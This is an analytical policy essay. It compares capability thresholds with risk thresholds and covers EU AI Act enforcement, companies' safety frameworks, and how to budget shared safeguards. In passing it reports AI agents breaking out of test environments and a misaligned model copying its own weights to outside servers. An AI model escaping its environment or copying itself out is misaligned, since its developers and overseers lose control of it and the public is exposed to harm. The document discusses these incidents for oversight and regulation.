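Most AI developers set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of AI ability that trigger required safeguards, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. A *risk threshold* is instead a limit on the probability of a given harm, such as a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 50 people.

A developer can test for a capability before release, and outsiders can repeat the test. But the result doesn't show how good the safeguards need to be. Suppose a model would cause such an attack with a yearly probability *U* if it had no safeguards, and the most that society will accept is *L*. The safeguards then have to prevent at least this share of the attacks:

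1 − L/U.

If *L* is one in 10,000 and *U* is one in 1,000, the safeguards must prevent 90% of attacks. If *U* could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100, they must prevent somewhere between zero and 99%. A developer that adopts a capability threshold and a standard set of safeguards has still made a judgement about *U* and *L*, but outsiders can't see that judgement.

Capability thresholds also don't account for how many people use a model or how it tends to behave. A model available to 1,000 vetted scientists is less likely to help a terrorist than the same model available to a billion people. Such a threshold also wouldn't reflect the improvement in behaviour from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's simulated break-in.

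Risk thresholds account for these differences, but they are easier to manipulate. A developer whose estimate is slightly above the limit can lower it by assuming fewer attackers or better monitoring, and it may be years before anyone can show that the assumption was wrong. The developer would have a much harder time hiding a model's ability to complete a test that outsiders can run.

The two kinds of threshold work best together. A regulator or developer can first choose an acceptable level of risk, then use a risk model to work out which test results and safeguards would mean the risk is below that level. Nuclear regulators did something similar when they set a goal for limiting deaths and a benchmark for core damage.

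### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the most developed attempt to handle misuse and misalignment through one official process. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. The experts who drafted the chapter expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

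Every company that signs must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other risks of similar importance. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for weak tests and safeguards that may fail. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds.

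The Code lets a company estimate a risk as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, but also as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or simply as "moderate". The company must decide whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is acceptable, but ratings like "moderate" and "unlikely" cannot be added together. The Code therefore joins the procedures without requiring estimates that can be combined.

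Companies also choose their own limits. For the four listed risks, they must define measurable levels based on a model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. Risk estimates and evidence about how the model tends to behave are optional. A company can therefore comply by using capability thresholds and arguing that those thresholds keep the risk acceptable.

The Code connects security and misalignment most closely where it covers model theft. Its definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees, so a company has to protect against copying by the model itself as well as by spies. The Code does not cover most ordinary security flaws. For example, it covers a prompt injection that leaks one customer's files only if the weakness could contribute to harm on a much larger scale.

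#### Enforcement since August 2026

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but it can demonstrate compliance another way. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, 2025, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

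The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four risks. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some about how developers secure, test and monitor their models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

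The agent break-ins may become the first major test of the Act. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies to its questions. The break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment, but the Act exempts some research activities.

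The outcome matters for risk estimates because the break-ins, which happened during testing, are some of the best evidence about misaligned agents. The Code asks companies to assess risks throughout development, but if the research exemption covers such tests, the Commission may have little power to make companies investigate and report the events it could learn the most from.

### What companies have committed to

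Before enforcement began, companies had made few measurable commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

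All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. In their policies, they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero for finding risks that weren't already on their lists. For loss of control, they typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use.

Stelling and colleagues rated companies' written commitments, not their actions, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a company is careless. The criteria came from a framework that their own organization, SaferAI, helped develop from practices in older industries. A company that rejects numerical limits for good reasons would still lose points. The scores date from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and began publishing regular Risk Reports, though Anthropic still rates misalignment in words rather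 than numbers.

A company can't use a more accurate risk estimate to decide whether to release a model until it has decided how much risk is too much. California's SB 53 doesn't set that limit.

### Safeguards that several teams need

A joint estimate can help with budgeting even without an agreed limit. One example is budgeting to protect model weights, the files of numbers a developer produces by training a model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

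In the earlier model theft example, halving the chance of theft prevented $5 million a year in losses from the theft itself and $10 million in losses from later cyberattacks. Suppose the same protection costs $12 million a year and saves another $3 million by making it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to an outside server.

| Team | Yearly loss prevented | Worth $12 million to this team alone? |
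|---|---|---|
| Security | $5 million | No |
| Misuse | $10 million | No |
| Misalignment | $3 million | No |
| All three | $18 million | Yes |

If each team has its own budget and counts only its own benefit, no team buys the protection. The teams could solve this without merging by sharing the cost in proportion to their benefits, paying about $3.3 million, $6.7 million and $2 million. To do so, they have to estimate their benefits in the same unit and avoid counting the same attack twice.

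Separate accounts can also make a safeguard look too good. Suppose recording all of an agent's actions prevents $10 million a year in harm from misalignment, but the recordings contain customers' private data and add $4 million a year in expected losses from leaks. The net benefit is $6 million, but the misalignment team would report $10 million.

Experts think many safeguards help with several risks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures. Depending on the kind of risk, between 62% and 87% of the experts agreed that independent audits before release would be effective. Such agreement helps identify safeguards that several teams should consider together. It doesn't show how much harm an audit would prevent, so it can't replace the dollar figures in the table.

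Most of the $13 million in benefits from preventing misuse and misalignment would go to people outside the company. A company that counts only its own losses would therefore still refuse to spend $12 million, however well its teams cooperate. A government can use a joint estimate to see the gap between the company's interest and everyone else's, but closing that gap would take regulation, liability or public money.

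### How one disputed number can take the whole budget

Ranking all safeguards by the harm they prevent can leave one kind of risk with no money. Suppose a government has $5 million to divide between fixing ordinary security flaws and preventing a misalignment catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The first $1 million spent on security flaws prevents $30 million in losses a year, and the first $1 million spent on misalignment reduces the yearly probability of the catastrophe by a tenth. In both cases, each further $1 million prevents half as much loss as the one before.

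The table shows the split that prevents the most expected loss, using the earlier range for the probability of a misalignment catastrophe.

| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Security flaws | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $5 million | $0 |
| One in 100,000 | $3 million | $2 million |
| One in 10,000 | $2 million | $3 million |
| One in 1,000 | $0 | $5 million |

The security flaws are the same in every row, but their budget falls from all of the money to none because of a probability that nobody can measure well. Whoever chooses that probability effectively decides the budget. A company has a reason to choose a low number if it wants to avoid expensive safeguards, as does a research group to choose a high one if it wants funding.

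The government could average the four probabilities. If it considers them equally likely, the average is about one in 3,600, and the best split is $1 million for security flaws and $4 million for misalignment. This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends mostly on the highest of the four probabilities.

It could also guarantee each side $1 million before ranking anything. In the top row, this would reduce the expected benefit by only 1.5%, because the fifth $1 million spent on security flaws does little good. In the bottom row, it would reduce the benefit by 1.7%. These reductions are small because the returns fall quickly. If the fifth $1 million did as much good as the first, the guarantee would reduce the benefit far more, but most programmes probably fix their easiest problems first. Like the fixed requirements for reactors and aircraft, fixed minimums protect against a badly wrong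 estimate.

#### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics think public debate already has a similar imbalance. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read headlines about AI threatening humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. They all then rated different risks.

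The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms, such as bias and misinformation. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. In every group, people remained more concerned about present harms than about existential risk.

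This is good evidence against the claim that alarming headlines make the public forget about present harms, at least immediately after reading them. We can't infer much about budgets from it, because participants could rate both risks as high, while a government that spends $5 million on one risk can't spend the same money on the other. The experiments also didn't test the officials and managers who divide the money, or the effects of seeing such headlines for years.

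### One assessment or several

The case for assessing the risks together is strongest where their evidence or safeguards overlap. A record of an agent breaking into a company can inform estimates of both security flaws and misalignment, but separate teams may never see each other's records. A joint assessment also makes trade-offs visible, so a government that spends a hundred times as much on one risk as on another has to explain why.

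But if one group produces all the numbers, it will probably know too little about some of them, because few specialists can check estimates of both biological weapons risk and how often prompt injections succeed. A combined total can also make weak estimates look more reliable than they are, as the summary of WASH-1400 did. Specialists can avoid much of this by making separate estimates in a common unit, while a small central group checks for overlaps and shared safeguards.

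A company that assesses its own product has a conflict of interest, even if the estimates are separate. The US Navy deals with this by keeping submarine design, control of materials, and construction and testing independent enough to check one another. For AI, Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. This would work only if the auditors had access to the underlying records, because with only the final estimates they could check the arithmetic but not whether monitoring missed half the incidents.

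Some risks have no obvious owner. In the Irregular case, the contractor was responsible for the test environment and the developers for the agents, but the break-ins required a failure of both. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies signing the Code must assign four responsibilities: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. This should prevent a risk shared by two teams in one company from going unowned, but it can't do so for a risk shared by separate companies.

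Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models that together triple the number of cyberattacks. If any one of them withdrew its model, criminals would use the other four, so each company can truthfully report that it adds almost no risk. The five reported increases would add up to roughly zero despite the tripling. Only someone who assesses all five companies together, such as a regulator, can include the increase in a list of risks.
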